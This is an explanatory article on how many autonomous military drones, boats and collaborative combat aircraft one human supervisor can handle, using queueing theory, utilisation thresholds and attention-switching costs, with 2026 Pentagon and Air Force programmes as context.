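# Spare operator capacity and attention-switching in the human supervision of autonomous military systems

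## What it means to supervise several autonomous military vehicles

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automated vehicles, monitors them and intervenes when needed, without steering them by hand. One operator can therefore look after several uncrewed aircraft, boats or ground vehicles at once. Someone steering a single drone by hand is busy throughout the flight, whereas a supervisor watches for long stretches and then has to help one vehicle, or two at the same time.

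Designers of such systems must decide how much of the supervisor's time the vehicles should take up. One principle is that a supervisor should not be fully busy in normal operations, because delays, missed events and failed transfers of control increase well before that point. The time and attention left free are the operator's spare capacity. The principle is hard to follow because commanders who are short of people have good reason to see an operator's free time as room for another vehicle.

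### The supervisor's work

*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, divides the supervisor's job into five roles taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The supervisor plans before the automation starts, instructs it, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the outcome. How much monitoring and intervention a mission needs depends on how well the supervisor planned it and instructed the automation.

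In a hypothetical example, an operator at a coastal station supervises four surveillance aircraft, each of which searches one sector of the sea: North, East, South or West. At the start of the watch, she gives each aircraft its sector, a height, a list of things to report and a boundary it must not cross, and its software works out the route. She then monitors a map, four video feeds and the readings for fuel and radio link.

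Later, East sends a request because its software has detected a vessel it cannot classify. The aircraft has stopped searching and is circling. The operator has to notice the alert, turn to East's display and diagnose the situation. She needs to establish what the aircraft was doing when it stopped, how much fuel it has and whether this is the boat that South reported ten minutes ago before she can decide whether East should follow the vessel, resume its search or wait while she consults a patrol ship. She enters the instruction, checks that the aircraft is carrying it out and returns to monitoring the other three, whose circumstances have changed in the meantime.

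Giving the order is often the shortest of these steps. Diagnosis depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator who has just spent several minutes on one aircraft may have little situation awareness of the next. Software can also offer a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues describe a simulation by Manzey and colleagues in which an automated aid identified faults but was occasionally wrong. Participants did better with the aid than without it, both at finding faults and at a second task, but about half followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong.

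### Management by exception

The consequences of a supervisor's late response depend on what the vehicle does in the meantime. In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues published a scale of ten levels of automation, from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer makes all decisions and ignores the human. Levels 5 and 6 matter most for supervisors. At level 5, the computer waits for the operator's approval before carrying out its suggestion. At level 6, which is called management by exception, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the action and acts if there is no veto.

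Suppose that South's software proposes to leave its sector and follow a fast boat while the operator is still occupied with East. Under level 5, South stays in its sector until she answers, and the boat may get away. Under level 6, with a veto period of thirty seconds, South leaves before she has read the message, so she loses her chance to stop it. Management by exception requires fewer answers from the operator, so it suits one person supervising many vehicles, but she can use the veto only if she has attention to spare.

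### How busy the operator is

Two quantities describe how much help a vehicle needs. Neglect time is how long an operator can leave it alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level, including time to diagnose the problem. Both can change even when the vehicle does not. An aircraft can go without help for longer over empty water than over a fishing fleet, and a clear display shortens interaction time.

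If each of the four aircraft has an average neglect time of 17 minutes and an average interaction time of 3 minutes, a full cycle lasts 20 minutes. Each aircraft therefore sends three requests an hour and takes up 9 minutes of the operator's time. Together, the four send twelve requests and take up 36 minutes of each hour, so utilisation, the share of working time in which an operator is occupied with a task, is 60 percent. Neglect time and interaction time also determine the fan-out, the theoretical maximum number of vehicles one operator can supervise.

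The calculation assumes that the operator attends to every aircraft as soon as it needs help. If an aircraft has to wait, its cycle grows longer and it sends fewer requests, so the operator's measured utilisation can drop a little while the aircraft perform worse. Utilisation alone therefore does not reveal wait time, which is the time a vehicle goes without the help it needs because the operator is busy or has not noticed. The 60 percent also covers only the handling of requests. In the remaining 24 minutes the operator scans her displays for faults that set off no alert, so much of the time that looks free on a staffing chart is time for monitoring.

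Workload is the mental demand that tasks place on an operator, and it can differ widely at the same utilisation. Three minutes confirming a routine change of route and three minutes judging whether a boat is hostile count equally as busy time, but they leave the operator in very different states. Chen and colleagues advise designers to choose a level of automation that keeps workload challenging but manageable, which implies that it can be too low as well as too high. The upper extreme is saturation, when demands arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. Seven of the aircraft in the example would saturate an operator because they would need 63 minutes of attention in every hour.

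### Why the question is pressing in 2026

The Pentagon is funding software that would put many more people in this operator's position. On 13 January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The software is meant to translate a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a fleet of vehicles of different makes. In the announcement (DIU, 2026), Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, director of the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why."

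Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) describes a project to replace a model in which each drone needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks. A service member without special training would instead give orders in plain English. One sample order is for the vehicles to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a certain line, so the software would have to monitor for that threat.

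Success would change both quantities in the example. A spoken sentence takes less time than a series of menus, so interaction time should fall, and software that can revise its own plan without consulting anyone should lengthen neglect time. The gain for diagnosis is less certain. An operator with a mixed fleet has to understand the problems of boats as well as those of aircraft, and the radio link may fail just when she needs it, leaving her unable to veto anything until it returns. The guidance to companies accounts for jamming and obstacles by requiring the software to show operators the true state of communications, to prevent "false assumptions of control."

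The evidence that one person can supervise several autonomous vehicles is thin so far. In a Pentagon experiment on 8 January 2026, Breaking Defense reported, a single operator designated the targets for a formation of four drones, which then struck three simulated tanks within seconds. This shows that one person can start a coordinated attack, but it has little bearing on a watch of several hours in which the vehicles keep needing help. On 19 November the Pentagon announced that its Orchestrator programme had advanced, and one of the officials involved said that it would "cut operator workload," according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The Pentagon will release the results of the challenge when it ends, so for now the lighter workload is an aim. Shephard's *US military seeks common controllers for drones and robotic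 systems* reported in October that the Air Force, Army, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command are all looking for common controllers for uncrewed systems.

Fighter pilots face a harder version of the task. The US Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters, and wants 500 of them ready for combat by 2032. Its briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes them as "battle managed" in teams, not "flown," and contrasts the direct control of older remotely piloted aircraft with "intent-based commands and monitoring," which is a description of supervisory control. The briefing also divides control of a CCA by role. Maintenance staff launch it and several kinds of platform direct it in the air, so a single flight may involve more than one handoff (the transfer of a vehicle from one operator or control station to another).

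In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed an Anduril YFQ-44A drone in flight for the first time. Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the pilot gave high-level directives, which the drone's software interpreted and executed.

How many CCAs one pilot will eventually direct is an open matter, and the proposals have tended upward:

- In March 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, planned on two for each of 500 fighters. By September 2024, Janes reported, he had moved past a range of three to five.
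- A month later Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-22 and the F-35, said that it was working on technology for up to eight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lockheed Working on Tech to Integrate F-35 with CCAs*.
- In January 2025 Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, said that tests and simulations pointed to a ratio "bigger than we thought." The exact number is classified, he added in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*.

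Pilots have controlled fewer vehicles in actual flights. In one air combat training scenario, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. In a simulator, Navy pilots have directed several CCAs from touch-screen tablets, according to NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics Joint Simulation Environment*.

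Unlike the operator on the coast, a pilot also has to fly her own aircraft, which takes up part of her time before any drone sends a request. Chen and colleagues describe an Army experiment with a similar double duty, in which participants detected and fired on targets while handling a ground robot and answering occasional messages. Their performance fell when the tasks overloaded them, and a more autonomous robot left them freer to concentrate on the other tasks. This is encouraging for the designers of CCAs, though each participant had only one robot, not eight.

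On 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a training and simulation conference that a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators in general. He warned that with Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected." Trevithick (2026) reported the remarks in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, which puts the ratios proposed over the years between 3:1 and 8:1 and finds it unclear which number the Air Force now expects.

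Cropsey's warning is a senior official's judgement, unsupported by measurement, and it concerns workload more than utilisation. The sensor data from a single drone could overwhelm a pilot even if the drone never needed help. He proposed an interface as simple as a telephone's, and did not ask for fewer drones per pilot or more controllers. Two days after he spoke, the Air Force confirmed that CCAs had left for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that flight trackers showed four of them on the way to Florida.

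### The argument for spare capacity

The argument for leaving operators some free time depends on four premises, any of which could be false or too weak to matter.

Requests arrive irregularly. If the twelve requests in the example came five minutes apart, the operator would finish each one two minutes before the next, and no aircraft would wait. She could supervise a fifth aircraft without causing delays. But a single squall may cause all four aircraft to need help in the same minute. The last one then waits nine minutes for attention, even though the total number of requests in the hour is the same.

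The switching cost is the extra time an operator takes, and the extra errors they make, when turning from one vehicle or task to another. If it is large, a cluster of requests harms performance more than the total interaction time suggests. If good displays can make it negligible, this part of the argument no longer applies.

Some events cannot wait for an operator's attention. A vehicle left circling for nine minutes may waste only fuel, but a thirty-second veto period would expire long before the operator responded. If every vehicle can hold safely until someone attends to it, delay is only inefficient, and a commander might reasonably accept a good deal of it in exchange for more vehicles.

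An operator with too many requests can pass an aircraft to a colleague only if that colleague has time to take it. A unit that plans for every operator to be fully busy therefore cannot rely on such handoffs as a substitute for spare capacity at each desk. To rely on them, it needs staffing slack, meaning operators or operator hours beyond what average demand requires.

If all four premises hold, some capacity should stay free in normal operations, but the premises do not determine how much. An operator at 60 percent utilisation and one at 85 percent both have spare time. Whether either has enough depends on how unevenly requests arrive, how much each switch disrupts the operator's work and how long the most urgent event can wait.

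There are three main objections to keeping spare operator capacity. The first is that people with little to do may stop paying attention and so be unprepared for an emergency. Chen and colleagues warn that where automation takes over completely, monitoring becomes a vigilance task that can lead to complacency and errors. The second is cost, since trained operators are expensive and their spare hours produce no additional surveillance on an ordinary day. The third is that autonomy may improve until vehicles rarely need help, which could give operators spare time without anyone planning for it. Kunkel said in 2025 that even simple algorithms had reduced pilots' workload enough for them to use larger numbers of drones effectively.

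## Utilisation: why delays grow before an operator is fully busy

The operator on the coast is busy 60 percent of the time, yet a squall can leave one of her four aircraft waiting nine minutes. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average delay caused by overlapping requests. It treats the operator as a server and each request from a vehicle as a customer. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes how US Navy researchers applied the theory to a simulated mission in which one person directs aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles in defence of an oil platform.

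Air traffic engineers faced the same problem much earlier. *Delays in Landing of Air Traffic*, a paper from the 1940s, starts from the finding that the average landing delay increases rapidly as the arrival rate approaches the airport's capacity. The same arithmetic applies to tasks waiting for an operator's attention.

### One operator, one queue

An operator's utilisation is ρ = λs, where λ is the rate at which requests arrive and s is the mean time each one takes. If 24 requests arrive an hour and each takes two minutes, utilisation is 80 percent.

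The simplest model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another. It also assumes that task times follow an exponential distribution, which means many short tasks and a few very long ones. The operator takes requests in order of arrival and never overlooks one. The mean wait W, from the moment a request arrives until she turns to it, is then

W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The formula above follows from two equations. A new request finds on average L requests ahead of it, counting the one in progress. Each will take another s minutes on average, even the one in progress, because an exponential task has the same expected time left however long it has already run. The average wait is therefore W = L × s. By Little's law, a general result about queues, the average number of requests present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays, so L = λ(W + s).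 Combining the two equations gives W = ρ(W + s), which rearranges to the formula.

For two-minute tasks the results are as follows.

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Requests that wait more than 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes | 44% |
| 21 | 70% | 4.7 minutes | 65% |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes | 76% |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes | 88% |
| 28.5 | 95% | 38 minutes | 94% |

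Raising utilisation from 50 to 70 percent means six more requests an hour and adds less than three minutes to the mean wait, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent means only one or two more requests an hour but adds twenty minutes. The operator can clear a backlog only in the time that new requests leave free, which falls from six minutes an hour at 90 percent to three at 95 percent. Baudin (2017), in *Saturation in Manufacturing Versus Service*, describes the same effect in a hospital emergency room. If the doctors go from 98 to 99 percent busy, their availability halves and the average number of patients doubles.

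Waits increase smoothly as utilisation rises, and the formula has no threshold at 70 or 80 percent where problems begin. The largest figures need some caution because they are long-run averages. At 95 percent utilisation, a queue takes days of steady traffic to settle at a mean wait of 38 minutes, so an operator who starts a four-hour watch with an empty queue will usually see shorter delays.

The last column shows that even an operator who is busy only half the time would reach 44 percent of requests too late for the thirty-second veto period described earlier. If the operator takes requests strictly in turn, having free time is not enough to meet so short a deadline, which is one reason to rank alerts by urgency.

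### Uneven tasks and bunched requests

Two operators with the same utilisation can have very different queues if one has more uneven work. Statisticians measure unevenness by the coefficient of variation, c, which is the standard deviation of the task times divided by their mean. As long as requests still arrive at random, the mean wait becomes

W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. For exponential tasks, c is 1 and the last factor equals 1. If every task takes exactly two minutes, c is 0 and the wait halves, to four minutes at 80 percent utilisation. If nine requests in ten take one minute and the tenth takes eleven, the mean is still two minutes, but c² is 2.25 and the wait at 80 percent grows to 13 minutes. At 70 percent it is 7.6 minutes, almost as long as the eight-minute wait for exponential tasks at 80 percent.

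The long tasks cause most of the delay because they fill more than half of the operator's busy time. When a request arrives while she is busy, she is therefore more likely to be working on an eleven-minute task than a one-minute one, even though one-minute tasks are nine times as common.

Nehme (2009) tested this effect in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by simulating one operator handling events from several vehicles. He began with three identical vehicles whose tasks took 28 seconds on average. He then lengthened one vehicle's tasks and shortened another's by the same amount, running 5,000 simulated missions at each setting. Utilisation did not change, because the average task length stayed the same, but the mean wait and its variability both increased. The increase became clear once the spread passed 40 percent, the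 point at which the three vehicles' tasks averaged 17, 28 and 39 seconds.

Nehme offers 40 percent as a boundary for designers, but the formula suggests that the extra delay grows smoothly, with the square of the spread, so the early part of the curve looks flat. If the three vehicles send the same number of requests and each vehicle's task times are exponential, a spread of 40 percent lengthens the wait by 11 percent and a spread of 100 percent lengthens it by 67 percent.

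Nehme's evidence from human operators is weaker. Operators of a mixed team of vehicles were significantly less busy than operators of a uniform team. Their vehicles waited slightly longer, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Bunched requests have a similar effect. Suppose requests always arrive in pairs, as they might when two aircraft fly into the same weather. If task times are exponentially distributed with a mean of two minutes, the mean wait rises from 4.7 to 8 minutes at 70 percent utilisation, and from 8 to 13 minutes at 80 percent. The second request in each pair must wait for the first, even if the operator is free when they arrive.

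Operators can sometimes spread out a bunch of tasks in advance, but this also takes time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes an experiment in which 12 participants each supervised four simulated strike aircraft and could ask to postpone a target if too much was about to happen at once. One version of the software highlighted future bottlenecks and suggested which target to move. Its users became fixated on perfecting the schedule, and in the busier scenario their aircraft spent longer in the queue than those of participants whose software fired automatically unless they vetoed it. Only three people used each version, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is plausible that rescheduling added to the tasks waiting for the operator's attention.

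### A fixed number of vehicles

The arithmetic so far has assumed an endless supply of requests. But an operator has only a few vehicles, and one that is already waiting for help does not usually ask for the same help again. Nehme models these requests as a loop. After the operator deals with a vehicle's request, the vehicle runs by itself for a while before sending another, and it cannot send a second request of the same kind until she has answered the first. If each of four aircraft can have only one request outstanding, no request has more than three ahead of it.

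The limit makes a large difference for the coastal operator. If her aircraft's neglect and interaction times are exponentially distributed with means of 17 and 3 minutes, the formula for an endless supply gives a mean wait of 4.5 minutes, but the loop model gives 1.7 minutes. This wait lengthens each aircraft's cycle from 20 minutes to 21.7, which lowers her utilisation from 60 to 55 percent.

With seven aircraft, the endless-supply formula gives no finite mean wait, because the same operator would be saturated and the queue would grow throughout the watch. In the loop, the mean wait settles at 5.1 minutes and her utilisation at 84 percent, and each aircraft spends a fifth of its time waiting. A commander who looked only at her utilisation would see 16 percent of her time apparently free and might conclude that she could take an eighth aircraft.

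The limit does not cover every event. Nehme separates requests that depend on the operator's last answer from events in the environment, such as a new threat area or a change in the weather, which can pile up without limit because they occur whether or not the operator has dealt with the previous one. One vehicle can also need several kinds of help at once. With four aircraft over calm, empty water, delays are close to those in the loop, but they move closer to those in the table when the same aircraft fly over a contested coast.

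### What a busy operator overlooks

An operator may not know that a vehicle is waiting. The formulas above leave this out because they assume that she notices every request and works at the same speed whatever her load. *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports an experiment with 74 participants in which vehicles waited longer because of the operator's inattention when utilisation was high. Adding the measured relation between utilisation and these delays to a simulation made it match the participants' results more closely and improved its predictions for other teams of vehicles.

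Nehme's thesis describes apparently the same experiment. After a short tutorial and practice, each participant supervised five simulated vehicles through a web page for ten minutes. The vehicles travelled to their targets by themselves. When one arrived, the participant had to find an object in its video, such as a car or a swimming pool. Participants also had to reroute vehicles around threat areas that appeared without warning. One group had five identical aircraft, and the other two had mixtures of aircraft and slower underwater vehicles.

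Nehme measured inattention as the time between a threat area first crossing a vehicle's path and the participant's response. He divided each session into windows of two and a half minutes and compared responses across levels of utilisation. With five identical aircraft, participants responded more slowly when they were 70 to 90 percent busy than when they were 60 to 70 percent busy. With both mixtures, they responded more slowly at 80 to 90 percent than at any level from 40 to 70 percent. Scores pooled across the groups were also lower at 80 to 90 percent than at 70 to 80 percent. Results at low utilisation conflicted. Compared with moderate levels, responses at 30 to 40 percent were slower with one mixture and faster with the other.

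These results suggest that being busy delays responses beyond the time spent in the queue, but they do not isolate this effect perfectly. Nehme chose threat areas because avoiding them was the participants' highest priority, so a slow response should mean that the participant had not noticed the threat area. However, someone in the middle of a video search may have noticed it and decided to finish the search first. Nehme also did not assign participants to levels of utilisation, so a participant who worked slowly would have been both busier and later to respond, even if being busy had no effect on attention.

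Cummings and Mitchell attributed a delay to a loss of situation awareness if an aircraft had a problem while the participant was inactive. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue. They made up 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter scenario and 72 percent in the busier one, so most of the delay built up during time that a staffing chart would show as free.

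Queueing can also cause more of the delay than inattention. In Nehme's simulation of the team of five identical aircraft, the mean wait for a video search was 39.5 seconds, of which 72 percent was queueing and 28 percent inattention. His task was faster and more repetitive than the strike mission, and more searches needed the same operator's attention. The main source of delay therefore depends on the work, and so does the remedy. Shorter tasks reduce queueing, while better alerts help when the operator has not noticed that a vehicle needs attention.

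Nehme used simulation to compare ways of reducing queueing delay. Halving the time each video search took cut the delay by 71 percent, doubling the time between searches cut it by 47 percent, and removing one aircraft cut it by 40 percent. Halving task time reduces utilisation as much as halving the number of requests, but it also means that each request holds up those behind it for less time.

He then tested the smaller team with fourteen new participants, who supervised four aircraft instead of five. Their utilisation was only about five percentage points lower than the earlier group's, but their mean wait was 19.7 seconds shorter, a reduction of roughly half. They also found slightly more objects, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a small reduction in utilisation can greatly reduce delay. However, the test was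 small and lasted ten minutes, and no mission depended on the fifth aircraft covering a particular place.

### Where the 70 percent limit comes from

Designers often quote a single figure for how busy a supervisor should be. Cummings and Mitchell write that operators "beyond 70% utilization experience significantly degraded performance," and they cite three references of quite different kinds.

The first is an experiment that Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published in 2007. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to urgent new targets while handling secondary tasks. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007) explains in a review of such studies that the missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and that the participants intervened only to change the missiles' missions. Each participant supervised 8,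 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had significantly worse situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain proposed 70 percent utilisation as a threshold for predicting the decline.

Comparing three fleet sizes can show that people cope with 12 missiles and struggle with 16, but it can't by itself show whether performance drops suddenly between those numbers or worsens steadily. The finding is still valuable because the study measured the decisions of military personnel, whereas the queueing formula covers only delay.

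The second reference is David Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task*, report that Schmidt used simulations to find how long controllers' tasks take, then compared the time required with the time available. The average task delay increased rapidly as utilisation rose from 65 to 75 percent. A smooth curve would produce this result. In the simplest queue, the wait grows by 52 percent between 55 and 65 percent utilisation, by 62 percent between 65 and 75, and by 89 percent between 75 and 85. Schmidt's result concerns delay rather than mistakes.

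The third is a book by the engineer William Rouse on models of how people and machines work together, not an experimental report. Most of the evidence therefore comes from one study of missile operators and one mathematical analysis of air traffic control. Lee and colleagues add that the 70 percent effect appeared again in 2010, when Cummings and others studied operators using planning software to control several uncrewed aircraft. Lee and colleagues call the finding robust, but their own experiment does not show a threshold.

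In that experiment, 28 students played a simplified version of air traffic control. They had one chance to choose a speed for each incoming aircraft that would keep it clear of the others, and they could fail by choosing badly or too late. Breaks of 8 to 30 seconds separated periods of continuous work. The chance of an error rose linearly with utilisation, the share of the current interval that the student had spent busy. On the fitted line, it was about 28 percent when utilisation was one third, 33 percent when it was 70 percent, and 36 percent when it was 90 percent.

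This counts against a sudden change at 70 percent, but less strongly than it might seem, because tiredness could explain part of the line. Each interval began with its break, so utilisation within it rose simply because the student kept working, and a student at 90 percent had gone longer without a rest than one at 50 percent. The effect did not carry over from one interval to the next, and it made no significant difference whether the breaks were many and short or few and long.

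The level of utilisation at which responses slowed also varied in Nehme's experiments, from above 70 percent with identical aircraft to above 80 percent with mixed teams. He recommends keeping utilisation near 60 to 70 percent, where he says waits caused by inattention are shortest, but participants with one of the mixed teams responded more slowly at that level than at 30 to 40 percent.

Based on these studies, 70 percent utilisation is a reasonable point at which to start worrying. The queueing curve is already steep enough there for a few extra requests to add noticeable delay, and several groups of operators did worse around that level. The evidence does not support treating it as a sharp threshold, however, and most of it comes from sessions of half an hour or less, far shorter than a military watch.

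### Two operators, both 70 percent busy

Suppose two operators each handle 21 requests an hour, and each request takes two minutes on average, so both are busy 70 percent of the time. One reviews images that her aircraft have marked as doubtful, and she can look away from an image at any moment. The other supervises boats as they dock with a ship, and he has to see each docking through once it has begun. Each occasionally receives an urgent alert with a thirty-second veto period and puts it at the head of the queue.

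The first operator drops the image and reads the alert. As long as she notices the alert, its wait is close to zero, so her utilisation hardly affects it. She loses time afterwards when she picks up the image again, but that delay comes from switching rather than queueing.

The alert has a 70 percent chance of reaching the second operator during a docking. If docking times are exponentially distributed, the docking in progress has two minutes left on average, so the mean wait across all alerts is 1.4 minutes, and he misses the veto period 55 percent of the time. To miss it only once in twenty alerts, he could be busy for only about 6 percent of his time, and no commander would staff a desk for so little work.

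A 70 percent limit is therefore stricter than the first operator needs for her alerts, and it does little to help the second. It would help him far more if the software could divide each docking into steps of exactly 20 seconds, with a safe pause after each. He could then answer any single alert within 20 seconds while still being busy 70 percent of the time. If a task cannot be divided, someone else has to watch for the alerts.

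The case also shows why a figure measured in one experiment may not apply to another. A video search in Nehme's simulation, a missile redirection and a docking may each take two minutes, but they differ in whether the operator can stop halfway and in what happens to the vehicle if he does.

### Busy time and mental demand

Donmez and colleagues use busy time, or utilisation, as a stand-in for workload. This is convenient because a computer can calculate utilisation from its own records while the operator works, without asking her anything, but it also makes utilisation and workload easy to confuse.

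Studies also define busy time differently. Cummings and Mitchell include perception and thought as well as action. Nehme counted the time participants spent interacting with the display, such as adding a waypoint or searching a video, and left out monitoring. An operator who spends half of each hour giving instructions and another quarter studying the map is 75 percent busy by the broader definition and 50 percent busy by Nehme's. Anyone who applies the 70 percent figure to a new control station needs to know which definition it is based on.

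Air traffic control has faced the same difficulty for longer. Researchers there often infer workload from counts, such as the number of aircraft or radio calls, but Smieszek, Joeres and Russwinkel (2015) object that this captures only the external load on the controller. The US Federal Aviation Administration plans its workforce partly with a model of the time controllers spend on tasks. The Transportation Research Board's *Air Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* reviews the model and judges it better than its predecessors because it accounts for the complexity of traffic as well as its volume.

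Better automation can lower an operator's utilisation while raising her workload. An operator who receives 24 requests an hour, of which nine in ten take one minute and the rest take eleven, is busy 80 percent of the time, and the mean wait is 13 minutes. If new software handles all the one-minute requests, her utilisation drops to 44 percent and the mean wait to a little over four minutes. But every request that still reaches her is an eleven-minute problem, with no easy ones in between.

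## Switching cost: what it takes to move attention between vehicles

When an operator switches to another vehicle, she first has to find out what it has been doing. The extra time and errors this involves are the switching cost. The queueing formula leaves out this time because it assumes that she can switch instantly.

Switching cost is the extra time the coastal operator needs compared with someone who has watched only East all morning. When East finds a vessel it cannot classify, both must examine the vessel and decide what the aircraft should do, but she must also learn how much fuel East has, where its camera is pointing and what it has already searched. Interaction time includes diagnosis, so a measured interaction time may already contain some of this extra time, and adding a separate allowance for switching could count that part twice.

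### The parts of a switch

Suppose East's request arrives at 10:00, while the operator is rerouting North. She notices the alert after 20 seconds but finishes with North first, at 10:02. She then spends 30 seconds reading East's display and two minutes dealing with the vessel. At 10:04:30 she goes back to checking West's fuel, which she had interrupted earlier, and needs ten seconds to find her place.

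East waits two minutes in the queue because the operator is busy. The 20 seconds before she notices the alert fall within those two minutes, so they add no delay. If she had been free when the request arrived, East would have waited only those 20 seconds. Slow noticing can therefore lengthen a vehicle's wait without adding to the operator's utilisation. The 30 seconds of reading and the ten seconds of finding her place add to her working time and delay the next request in the queue.

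Switching away from a vehicle may take no measurable time, but it can cause mistakes. An operator who has learned in one mission that friendly forces are south of the target may still assume this after she switches to an aircraft where they are somewhere else. Lefebvre, Wright and colleagues (2008) call this negative transfer in *Get-in-the-Zone (GITZ) Transition Display Format*.

Rebuilding the picture of East is difficult partly because people often fail to notice changes, which is known as change blindness. Chen and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which participants monitored video from one uncrewed aircraft and one ground vehicle, and had to report whenever a target's icon moved on a map. Half of the moves happened while the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed, and the rest while participants were concentrating on the aircraft. Participants missed most of the moves,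 especially those during the flashing. Even an operator with only two vehicles can therefore look straight at a map after returning to it and not notice that it has changed.

### What 30 seconds does to the queue

If 18 requests arrive each hour and each takes two minutes, the operator is busy 60 percent of the time and the mean wait is 3 minutes. If she also needs 30 seconds to reorient herself before each request, she is busy 75 percent of the time and the mean wait rises to 7.5 minutes.

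| Reorientation per request | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 3 minutes |
| 5 seconds | 62.5% | 3.5 minutes |
| 15 seconds | 67.5% | 4.7 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 75% | 7.5 minutes |
| 45 seconds | 82.5% | 13 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 90% | 27 minutes |

Half a minute of reorientation per request adds four and a half minutes to the wait because each reorientation also delays the requests behind it. The vehicle then waits another half minute while the operator reorients to it, so the operator starts on its problem after 8 minutes on average, compared with 3 if switching took no time.

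These figures assume an endless supply of requests and exponentially distributed times. If task times vary in this way but reorientation always takes exactly 30 seconds, the mean wait is 6.2 minutes, still twice the original. As in the earlier examples, vehicles in a small fleet would wait less.

The table also shows that five seconds of switching time per request would hardly matter to a unit planning its staffing, but 30 seconds would raise an operator's load from a comfortable level to one at which several studies found slower responses.

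### Costs measured with simulated robots

In laboratory studies, people consistently respond more slowly and make more errors just after changing task, according to Chen and colleagues. There is some evidence that this effect is smaller when people receive a cue or have time to prepare.

Chen and colleagues also describe a 2006 study by Squire and others of a delegation interface, which lets the operator decide how much to hand over to the automation. Participants played a simulated game between teams of robots. Switching tasks slowed their responses by several seconds, especially when automation was involved, and so did switching between attack and defence. Yet they completed missions faster when they could choose between a ready-made sequence of automated actions and guiding robots from point to point, even with the switching this involved.

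Squire and Raja Parasuraman followed this in 2010 with an experiment in which people supervised four or eight semi-autonomous robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants took longer when they chose to switch to a different task than when they repeated one. Switching took even longer when the robots were highly automated. The number of robots did not affect how much time switching added.

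The result for automation is awkward for designers, who use automation to reduce the number of requests. One plausible reason is that an operator who hands over a whole sequence of actions knows less about how far the robots have got. But the extra reorientation time need not cancel the benefit of fewer requests. Suppose better software halves the requests in the example from 18 to 9 an hour and doubles the reorientation time to a minute. Utilisation falls from 75 to 45 percent, and the mean wait falls from 7.5 minutes to about 2.5. The wait would return to its old level only if reorientation took about two and a quarter minutes.

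The result for the number of robots bears on how quickly an operator's load grows with the fleet. Six aircraft that each send three requests an hour would produce the 18 requests in the example. If each switch still takes 30 seconds, a seventh aircraft raises the work from 45 minutes an hour to 52.5. If every added aircraft also made each switch slower, the load would grow faster than the fleet, and a test with four vehicles would be a poor guide to eight. If switching time is constant, removing an aircraft reduces the number of switches but does not shorten the rest. To shorten them, a designer has to change the tasks, the automation or the display.

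Extending this finding to a military control room would be risky. Squire and Parasuraman compared only two team sizes, and although they found no difference, they may have missed a small one. They also measured switches between tasks, which don't always involve switching between vehicles. Their operators followed a single game played by all the robots, whereas the coastal operator has to keep track of four sectors.

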